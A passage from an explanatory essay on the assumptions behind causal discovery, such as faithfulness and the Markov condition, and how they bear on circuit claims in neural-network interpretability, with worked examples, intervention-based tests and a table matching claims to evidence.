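Since such a model always exists, the question is whether it is plausible. Jahn and Janzing look at how much covariance it leaves for hidden common causes. Leaving variables out of a model normally turns some of them into hidden causes, so the full model should need less hidden influence than the separate pairs do. The score is

(sum of squared unexplained covariances in the pairs) − (the same sum in the full model),

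and a negative value counts against the claims.

Suppose income, sanitation and life expectancy each have variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. A language model generates three causal claims: income raises sanitation by 0.5, income raises life expectancy by 0.5, and sanitation raises life expectancy by 0.5. Each claim alone exactly explains the correlation between its two variables, but together they imply that income raises life expectancy by 0.25 directly and by another 0.25 through sanitation. Income then adds 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 to the correlation between sanitation and life expectancy, on top of the claimed effect of 0.5. The total is 0.625, so the full model must include a hidden cause that contributes −0.125 to match the observed correlation of 0.5. The score is −0.125², or about −0.016.

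This test does not assume faithfulness, but it makes the similar assumption that hidden influences don't happen to offset the visible ones. Jahn and Janzing prove that true claims have a positive score on average if the direct effects are random, independent and centred on zero. In simulations, most true lists scored above zero, and fewer did as the researchers added errors.

Several language models were given the correlations among seven variables from Gapminder, a collection of country statistics, and asked about those variables. More capable models tended to score higher, but many models scored below zero. Because randomly drawn effects scored above zero, a positive score is almost no evidence for a list of effects, but a negative score is some evidence against it.

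For a list of yes-or-no causal claims, Jahn and Janzing count the fewest claims that would have to change for the list to satisfy three rules. The claimed effects must not form a loop. If one variable affects a second and the second affects a third, the list must also say that the first affects the third. And if the claims imply that two variables share a common cause, the list must say so. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard, so they use an approximation that can overestimate it.

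These rules depend on acyclicity and faithfulness, so a list of true claims can break them. In our example, exercise affects eating and eating affects weight, but exercise has no total effect on weight. Claims about illness, unemployment and poverty can form a loop if they leave out dates. A vague list can satisfy the rules more easily. The only list from a language model that satisfied all three asserted every connection it could.

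### Checks inside a network

In a neural network, researchers can find the causal arrows by experiment and then check whether the recorded activations are consistent with them. This largely avoids the problem of not knowing which assumption failed.

**Exact interventions** help test both the Markov condition and faithfulness. Zhang and Spirtes define X as a direct cause of Y if, for some fixed setting of all the other variables in the graph, changing X changes the probability of Y. This experiment is rarely possible in medicine, but in a network it takes one extra run per setting. In the square example, changing A by one unit with X and B held fixed changes Y by 0.8, which confirms the arrow A → Y. The same method finds the other three arrows, even though intervening only on X does not change the average of Y.

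Comparing these results with recorded activations separates two kinds of failure. If two components are correlated but setting the earlier one never changes the later one, a common cause connects them, and a graph that omits it violates the Markov condition. If an intervention reveals an arrow but the two components are independent in the recorded data, faithfulness fails. By definition, an arrow requires an effect under only *some* setting of the other variables, so one null result cannot rule it out, as with the two detectors for Mary.

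**Joint ablation** guards against wrongly inferring "no arrow" from "no effect". That inference is the experimental counterpart of faithfulness, and it is unreliable when backup components take over from an ablated one, as they did for the name movers in GPT-2. Ablating components together can reveal these backups, but testing every combination soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 trios, so researchers need a reason to choose particular groups.

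**Trying several replacement values** helps check the same inference. Suppose a component is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, and a later component responds to its square. Swapping values between prompts changes nothing, but replacing them with zero, their average, lowers the response from 1 to 0. Someone who tried only one of these replacements could conclude either that the component has an effect or that it has none, depending on which one they tried. Varying the value gradually, as in the dose experiments, also shows whether an effect appears only at values the network never produces on its own.

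**Random baselines** show whether a result is specific to the chosen components. A researcher can ablate random components of similar size and depth, or shuffle the labels of a proposed graph as Eulig and colleagues do. For a transformer, it makes sense to shuffle only within layers, because components in neighbouring layers may be more strongly correlated than distant ones, and a graph could beat freely shuffled versions just by reflecting that pattern. Random baselines test the strength of the evidence rather than any single assumption.

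**Models with known circuits**, such as those in InterpBench, let researchers test a method and all its assumptions together. CircuitLasso missed edges in these models, which is a reason to distrust missing arrows in its other graphs. A good score would be weaker evidence about the method's reliability on large language models, because the InterpBench transformers are small and may have fewer backup components and fewer effects that cancel out.

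A transformer's design guarantees acyclicity only for variables defined separately at each layer and position. If a graph uses variables averaged over positions, researchers can check for a loop through the text by comparing the effects of interventions when the text is fixed with their effects when the model generates its own text.

### A procedure for a proposed circuit

1. Define each variable by its component, layer and position, and state which prompts the claim covers. Remove variables that overlap by definition or that others fully determine.
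2. Use the network's order to rule out impossible arrows, including arrows within a layer between components that run in parallel.
3. Run the method on a model with a known circuit. If it misses many true edges there, don't interpret missing arrows as evidence of no effect.
4. On new prompts, test the independences that the graph implies, and compare the failures with those of graphs shuffled within layers. If the graph does no better, look for omitted common causes.
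5. Test each important arrow by intervening with the other variables held fixed, at several settings and with several replacement values. Do the same for any missing arrow that the conclusion depends on.
6. Before calling a component irrelevant, ablate it together with its likely backups, and compare the damage with that from random groups of the same size.
7. Report where interventions and recorded activations disagree, and whether the disagreement is a dependence without an effect or an effect without a dependence.

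## Weaker assumptions and how researchers justify them

Faithfulness rules out many kinds of failure, but a given method may need to rule out only some of them. Several weaker conditions could replace it. *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024) lists some of these conditions and attributes the lack of research on most of them to how hard they are to analyse.

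### Looking at three variables together

PC loses the staircase light because it looks for dependence between pairs, and no two of the three variables are dependent. Marx and colleagues propose a condition called 2-adjacency faithfulness, which also accepts evidence from trios. In slightly simplified form, it requires that for every arrow between X and Y, one of two things holds:

- X and Y are dependent whatever else we hold fixed;
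- there is a third variable Z such that any two of X, Y and Z are dependent whenever we hold the third fixed, whatever else we also hold fixed.

The light meets the second requirement. Each switch predicts the record once we know the other switch's position, and when the record reads "on", the switches are in different positions 90% of the time. Given the Markov condition, three such variables must include a collider, so two of them affect the third.

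We don't yet know which of the three variables is the effect, but we can find out by adding a fourth. Suppose the building has power only half the time, at random, and the light needs power. The record then reads "on" 50% of the time with power and 10% without. Among cases where the record reads "on" and switch 2 is up, switch 1 is down 90% of the time with power and 50% without. If switch 1 were an effect of the record and switch 2, holding both fixed would make it independent of the power. The same argument rules out switch 2 as the effect, so the effect must be the record.

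Without a helpful fourth variable, the direction stays unknown. The condition also fails for a light with three switches that each reverse it, because no trio of variables shows any dependence. There are also far more trios to consider than pairs, with 10.7 billion trios among 4,000 variables compared with 8 million pairs. Marx and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm to find the variables most closely connected to a chosen one, but left a full discovery algorithm for later work.

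### Choosing the sparsest graph

Another option is to assume frugality, which means that no graph with fewer edges than the true one satisfies the Markov condition. Marx and colleagues credit this assumption to a 2017 paper by Forster, Weinberger and others.

For the staircase light, a graph with fewer than two edges leaves some variable unconnected, which wrongly implies that the other two can't predict it. Three graphs with two edges satisfy the Markov condition, one for each possible common effect, so frugality identifies the correct number of edges but can't determine where they go.

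It does better on the square, where X affects Y through A and B and the two routes cancel. Each of the four true edges joins variables that stay dependent whichever other variables we condition on, so every graph that fits the data must include all four. Only graphs in the true equivalence class direct these edges in a way that fits the data. PC produced conflicting arrowheads here.

Frugality fails on the exercise example because the false graph has two edges and the true one has three. Searching for the sparsest graph also takes a lot of computation. For each possible order of the variables, we draw an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one if they are dependent given all the other variables before the later one, then count the arrows. Ten variables have 3.6 million orders and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so practical algorithms try only some of them and can miss the sparsest graph.

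### Interventional faithfulness

Researchers who can run experiments may make an assumption about the effects of interventions instead of about dependences. *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions* (Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou, 2024) defines interventional faithfulness, which requires that whenever one variable affects another, directly or indirectly, intervening on the first changes the distribution of the second by more than a threshold ε. In the river example, forcing more rain must noticeably change both the river and the cellar.

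Their method looks for an order that puts each variable before the ones it changes. If the researcher intervenes on every variable and the condition holds, the best-scoring order is correct. With fewer interventions, an arrow may come out backwards, but only if neither of its ends received an intervention. If each variable in the river graph has a 50% chance of receiving one, neither end does a quarter of the time.

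A causal order contains less information than a causal graph. Knowing that rain comes before the river and the river before the cellar doesn't tell us whether rain also reaches the cellar directly. For a transformer, a method that finds only the order adds little, because the design already fixes that order.

One large advantage of the condition over ordinary faithfulness is that it remains usable with hidden common causes. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) explains that this is because the condition only compares a variable's distribution with and without an intervention. For example, even if a hidden topic affects how often both "goal" and "referee" appear, inserting "goal" into every document won't change how often "referee" appears.

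Cancellation is still a problem because, in our example, making people exercise more leaves the distribution of weight loss unchanged, even though exercise is a direct cause. Chevalley and colleagues also analyse a relaxed case in which an intervention changes only a variable's direct effects, and say this covers routes that cancel. It covers the square, where X has no direct arrow to Y, but not the exercise example.

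### Discovery by intervention alone

Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, found a condition they call intervention-immediacy faithfulness, which allows both kinds of cancellation. It applies only when the arrow A → C is the sole causal route from A to C, including when a researcher has cut other routes by fixing variables along them. In that case, intervening on A must change C.

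Exercise must therefore change eating, since only one route connects them. It need not change weight loss, which it affects by two routes. If we hold eating fixed, only the direct route is left, so exercise must change weight loss, and it does, by 0.6 per unit.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Intervene on each variable separately and draw an arrow to everything that changes. In the exercise example this gives exercise → food and food → weight loss. In the square it gives X → A, X → B, A → Y and B → Y.
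2. Wherever arrows form a chain, add an arrow from its start to its end. This adds exercise → weight loss in the first example and X → Y in the second.
3. Test every arrow. Find the smallest set of variables that cuts all the other routes between its ends, fix that set, and intervene on the arrow's starting variable as well. If the variable at the other end doesn't change, delete the arrow. Exercise → weight loss survives, while X → Y goes because X has no effect on Y once A and B are fixed.

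For n variables, this takes n interventions in the first step and a number that grows with n² in the third. The researcher may have to set several variables at once, up to one more than the largest number of non-overlapping routes between two variables with no arrow between them. The square therefore needs three. If the researcher can't set that many at once, some false arrows remain. For example, interventions on one variable at a time can't distinguish A → B → C from the same graph with an extra arrow A → C.

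In linear models, a strong version of the condition for average effects holds exactly when every coefficient has an absolute value of at least λ. If ten coefficients are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and λ is 0.01, about 10% of models violate it. Uhler and colleagues found that about 90% of random graphs averaging ten edges violated strong faithfulness at the same λ. The two thresholds measure different things, but the rates differ because weak arrows violate both conditions, while near-cancellations violate only strong faithfulness.

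Mazaheri and colleagues tested the procedure on 30 random ten-variable graphs with about 25 edges each, using 1,000 samples per intervention. When interventions could set any number of variables and shifted each one by ten times the standard deviation of its noise, the output had about 4 wrong edges. The procedure did better than two other methods that also use independence tests. With shifts of one standard deviation, it had no clear advantage.

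The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because it could request extra experiments on several variables at once, while the others had only the single interventions. A further test, meant to show robustness to cancellation, used coefficients between −0.1 and 0.1. With shifts of five standard deviations, the new method made about 6 errors, against 15 to 19 for the others. But a two-step route in these models has an effect of at most 0.01, too small to cancel most direct effects, so the test mainly shows how well the methods detect weak arrows. Large interventions make weak arrows easier to detect. With a coefficient of 0.05, a shift of five standard deviations moves the affected variable's average by 0.25, or about 5.6 standard errors, while the corresponding correlation in 1,000 passive observations is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero.

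The procedure assumes acyclicity and no hidden common causes, and it needs interventions that completely override a variable's usual causes, as ablation and patching do. Testing every pair of heads in different layers is feasible in GPT-2 small, which has 9,504 such pairs, but two layers with 32,768 autoencoder features each have about a billion pairs between them. Very large shifts are also riskier in a network than in a linear model because they can produce effects that never occur in normal use.

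Two familiar cases violate intervention-immediacy faithfulness. One is a light controlled by two staircase switches, which is an exclusive-or. Flipping one switch still leaves the light on half the time, so the first step finds no arrows. The first step also misses the effect of a perfectly dormant backup. Intervention-immediacy faithfulness does hold in the exercise example, where 2-adjacency faithfulness fails, but 2-adjacency faithfulness holds for exclusive-or.

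### Allowing hidden causes and loops

Researchers also lose information when they replace the other assumptions. FCI allows hidden common causes, but its output often doesn't show whether one variable causes another or something unmeasured causes both. RCD also allows hidden common causes but requires further assumptions about the equations.

Algorithms based on σ-separation allow loops but reveal little about the causal structure within them. In the ring A → B → C → D → A, for example, conditioning on B doesn't block the path from A to C, because B's outgoing arrow stays within the loop. No two of the four variables can be separated, so these algorithms can't distinguish the ring from a loop in which every variable directly affects every other. Methods based on independent component analysis can learn more if the equations are linear and the noise is non-Gaussian, though several models may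 still fit.

### Four justifications

**Background knowledge**, especially about the order of the variables, is useful because it comes from outside the data. If we know that exercise comes before eating and eating before weight loss, we can test whether weight loss depends on exercise given eating. It does, so we keep the arrow from exercise to weight loss that PC deleted. When the order is known and all common causes are measured, minimality can replace faithfulness, as long as no variable determines another. This also works for the staircase light example. The background knowledge has to be correct, though, and a timestamp is stronger evidence of order than five identical answers from a language model.

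**A known order of computation** is the best background knowledge of this kind, and every transformer has one. It rules out with certainty any arrow from a later computation to an earlier one. But the argument in the last paragraph also requires that common causes are measured and that there are no deterministic relations among the variables, and recorded activations usually violate at least one of these conditions. The order therefore justifies the direction of an arrow in a fitted circuit but not the arrow's existence.

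Typicality is the argument that exact cancellations have probability zero. Mazaheri and colleagues accept it for randomly generated models but, like Andersen, expect cancellation in evolved and engineered systems. This is a good reason to distrust the argument when it is applied to cells and trained networks, although it doesn't show that the cancellation is exact. Interventional faithfulness relies on the same argument, since Chevalley and colleagues prove that it holds with probability one, at a threshold of zero, for linear models with random coefficients. Intervention-immediacy faithfulness is easier to defend in linear models because it requires each effect to be large enough, rather than requiring that a set of effects not cancel.

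**Treating the graph as a summary** involves no causal claim, so it doesn't require these assumptions. CircuitLasso takes roughly this position in its appendix. A summary is reasonable for choosing which connections to test, but anyone who uses the graph to predict the result of an ablation is making a causal claim and needs the assumptions.

### Matching claims to evidence

Much of the debate in interpretability is about whether researchers make such claims without noticing. Joshi and colleagues sort claims into three levels, which they take from Judea Pearl:

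- **Association:** an activation predicts whether the model will refuse.
- **Intervention:** changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, over a set of prompts.
- **Counterfactual:** on one particular prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse.

Evidence at one level does not justify claims at a higher one. In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that 53.5% of claims used language stronger than their methods supported. The figure depends on how they read certain words. They classed "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" as counterfactual, and ignored hedges such as "may". Excluding cases that rested only on conventional wording lowers the figure to 47%. Language models assigned the labels, humans checked some of them, and seven models agreed only moderately. The study is decent evidence of loose wording, but Joshi and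 colleagues warn against reading it as evidence that the findings are wrong.

They also regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable. This seems too pessimistic for single components of a network. A network is deterministic once we fix the prompt and any random sampling, so we can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see what would have happened. This is harder for a concept such as honesty, because we first have to decide what it means to change honesty and nothing else.

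Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask researchers who make causal claims to list the assumptions behind them, test at least one, and explain what changes if the assumptions fail. For activation patching, one assumption is that patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel route. For sparse autoencoders, one is that the features are the model's own units. Lin and Liu cite earlier work in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, which counts against that assumption.

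They audited ten papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Eight at least partly relied on a score, such as circuit faithfulness, in place of stated assumptions. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its two coders read only abstracts and basic details like the title and venue. An abstract can't show whether the paper has a section on assumptions, so this result adds almost no evidence. The number of papers counted as substituting a score ranged from 19 to 26, depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved.

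The proposal is still sensible. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might paste in standard paragraphs, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that some result could contradict.

### When several explanations pass the same tests

Even careful experiments may leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive-or. With two hidden layers of three neurons, it was small enough for them to check every circuit. They found 85 circuits that each gave the right answers on their own, with an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

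The researchers also started with two possible algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to neurons. Larger networks generally had more explanations, but training on several tasks at once reduced the number.

These networks are far simpler than language models, and many of the circuits may differ only in minor ways. The ambiguity is also limited to the simplified account and doesn't extend to which neurons affect which. But the result shows that passing a standard test can't justify calling a circuit the only correct one. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring simpler explanations still left more than one candidate.

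Different methods can also produce disagreements that are hard to resolve. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found both partly correct, but inconsistencies in method made the two papers impossible to compare directly.

*Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the problem starts earlier, with the choice of variables. Before asking whether a head causes truthfulness, someone has to decide what counts as truthful, and causal inference has no rule for that. The essay argues that researchers still make this decision when they use unsupervised methods to let the data choose, because they choose the input and the algorithm. It recommends that researchers publish how they defined and labelled their variables, and that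 people check samples by hand.

This is good advice, but "subjective" overstates the point. Data can count against a choice of variables. If a variable records only whether a document is about sport, the words "goal" and "referee" remain dependent given that variable, which suggests that it is too coarse. Researchers must choose variables before testing anything, but they can revise them afterwards.

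### Is practical success enough?

Some researchers doubt that these assumptions matter if a method works. Joshi and colleagues report that Neel Nanda and colleagues want to judge interpretability by success on tasks chosen as steps toward an ultimate goal. Méloux and colleagues discuss accepting several incompatible explanations if each helps people predict or control the model.

For many purposes, a direct test of the result is better evidence than a list of assumptions that nobody can check. For example, removing gender-related features made a profession classifier far more accurate on balanced data, and nobody needs the true causal graph to use the classifier on similar biographies.

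A method that works under one set of conditions can fail when they change. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's knowledge that fail when someone rephrases the question, and probes that stop working on new kinds of text. McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, gives the example of the theory that bad air causes disease. Foul smells did predict outbreaks, and the sanitation that the theory encouraged often improved health. But the theory would have led people to trust contaminated water that smelled clean. A method's success supports using it where it has worked, but extending it further requires some reason to think that the same causes are at work.

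### Common claims and what they require

| Claim | Evidence | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Two words or activations are dependent | Recorded data | The records represent the population, and the test allows for related records |
| Some causal connection explains the dependence | Recorded data | The Markov condition holds for a large enough set of variables, and selection did not create the dependence |
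| X is a direct cause of Y, according to PC | Recorded data | Markov condition, faithfulness, acyclicity, no hidden common causes, and accurate tests |
| X has no direct effect on Y, because PC found no edge | Recorded data | Adjacency faithfulness, and any real dependence is strong enough to detect |
| An earlier component directly affects a later one, according to a regression | Activations and the network's order | No omitted common causes, no determinism, and a suitable form of equation |
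| Changing a component changes the output | Ablation or patching | The prompts and replacement values are relevant to the claim |
| A component does not matter | Ablation with little effect | No backup or cancellation hid its role, and other replacement values would also have little effect |
| This is the only circuit for a behaviour | Ablation and circuit faithfulness | No other circuit passes the same tests |
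| The model uses a feature to represent a concept | Interventions on the feature | The concept has a clear definition, and the feature matches it across different kinds of prompts |
| One thing causes another in the world, according to a language model | The model's answers | The training text is right about it, and the question specifies the variables and whether the effect must be direct |
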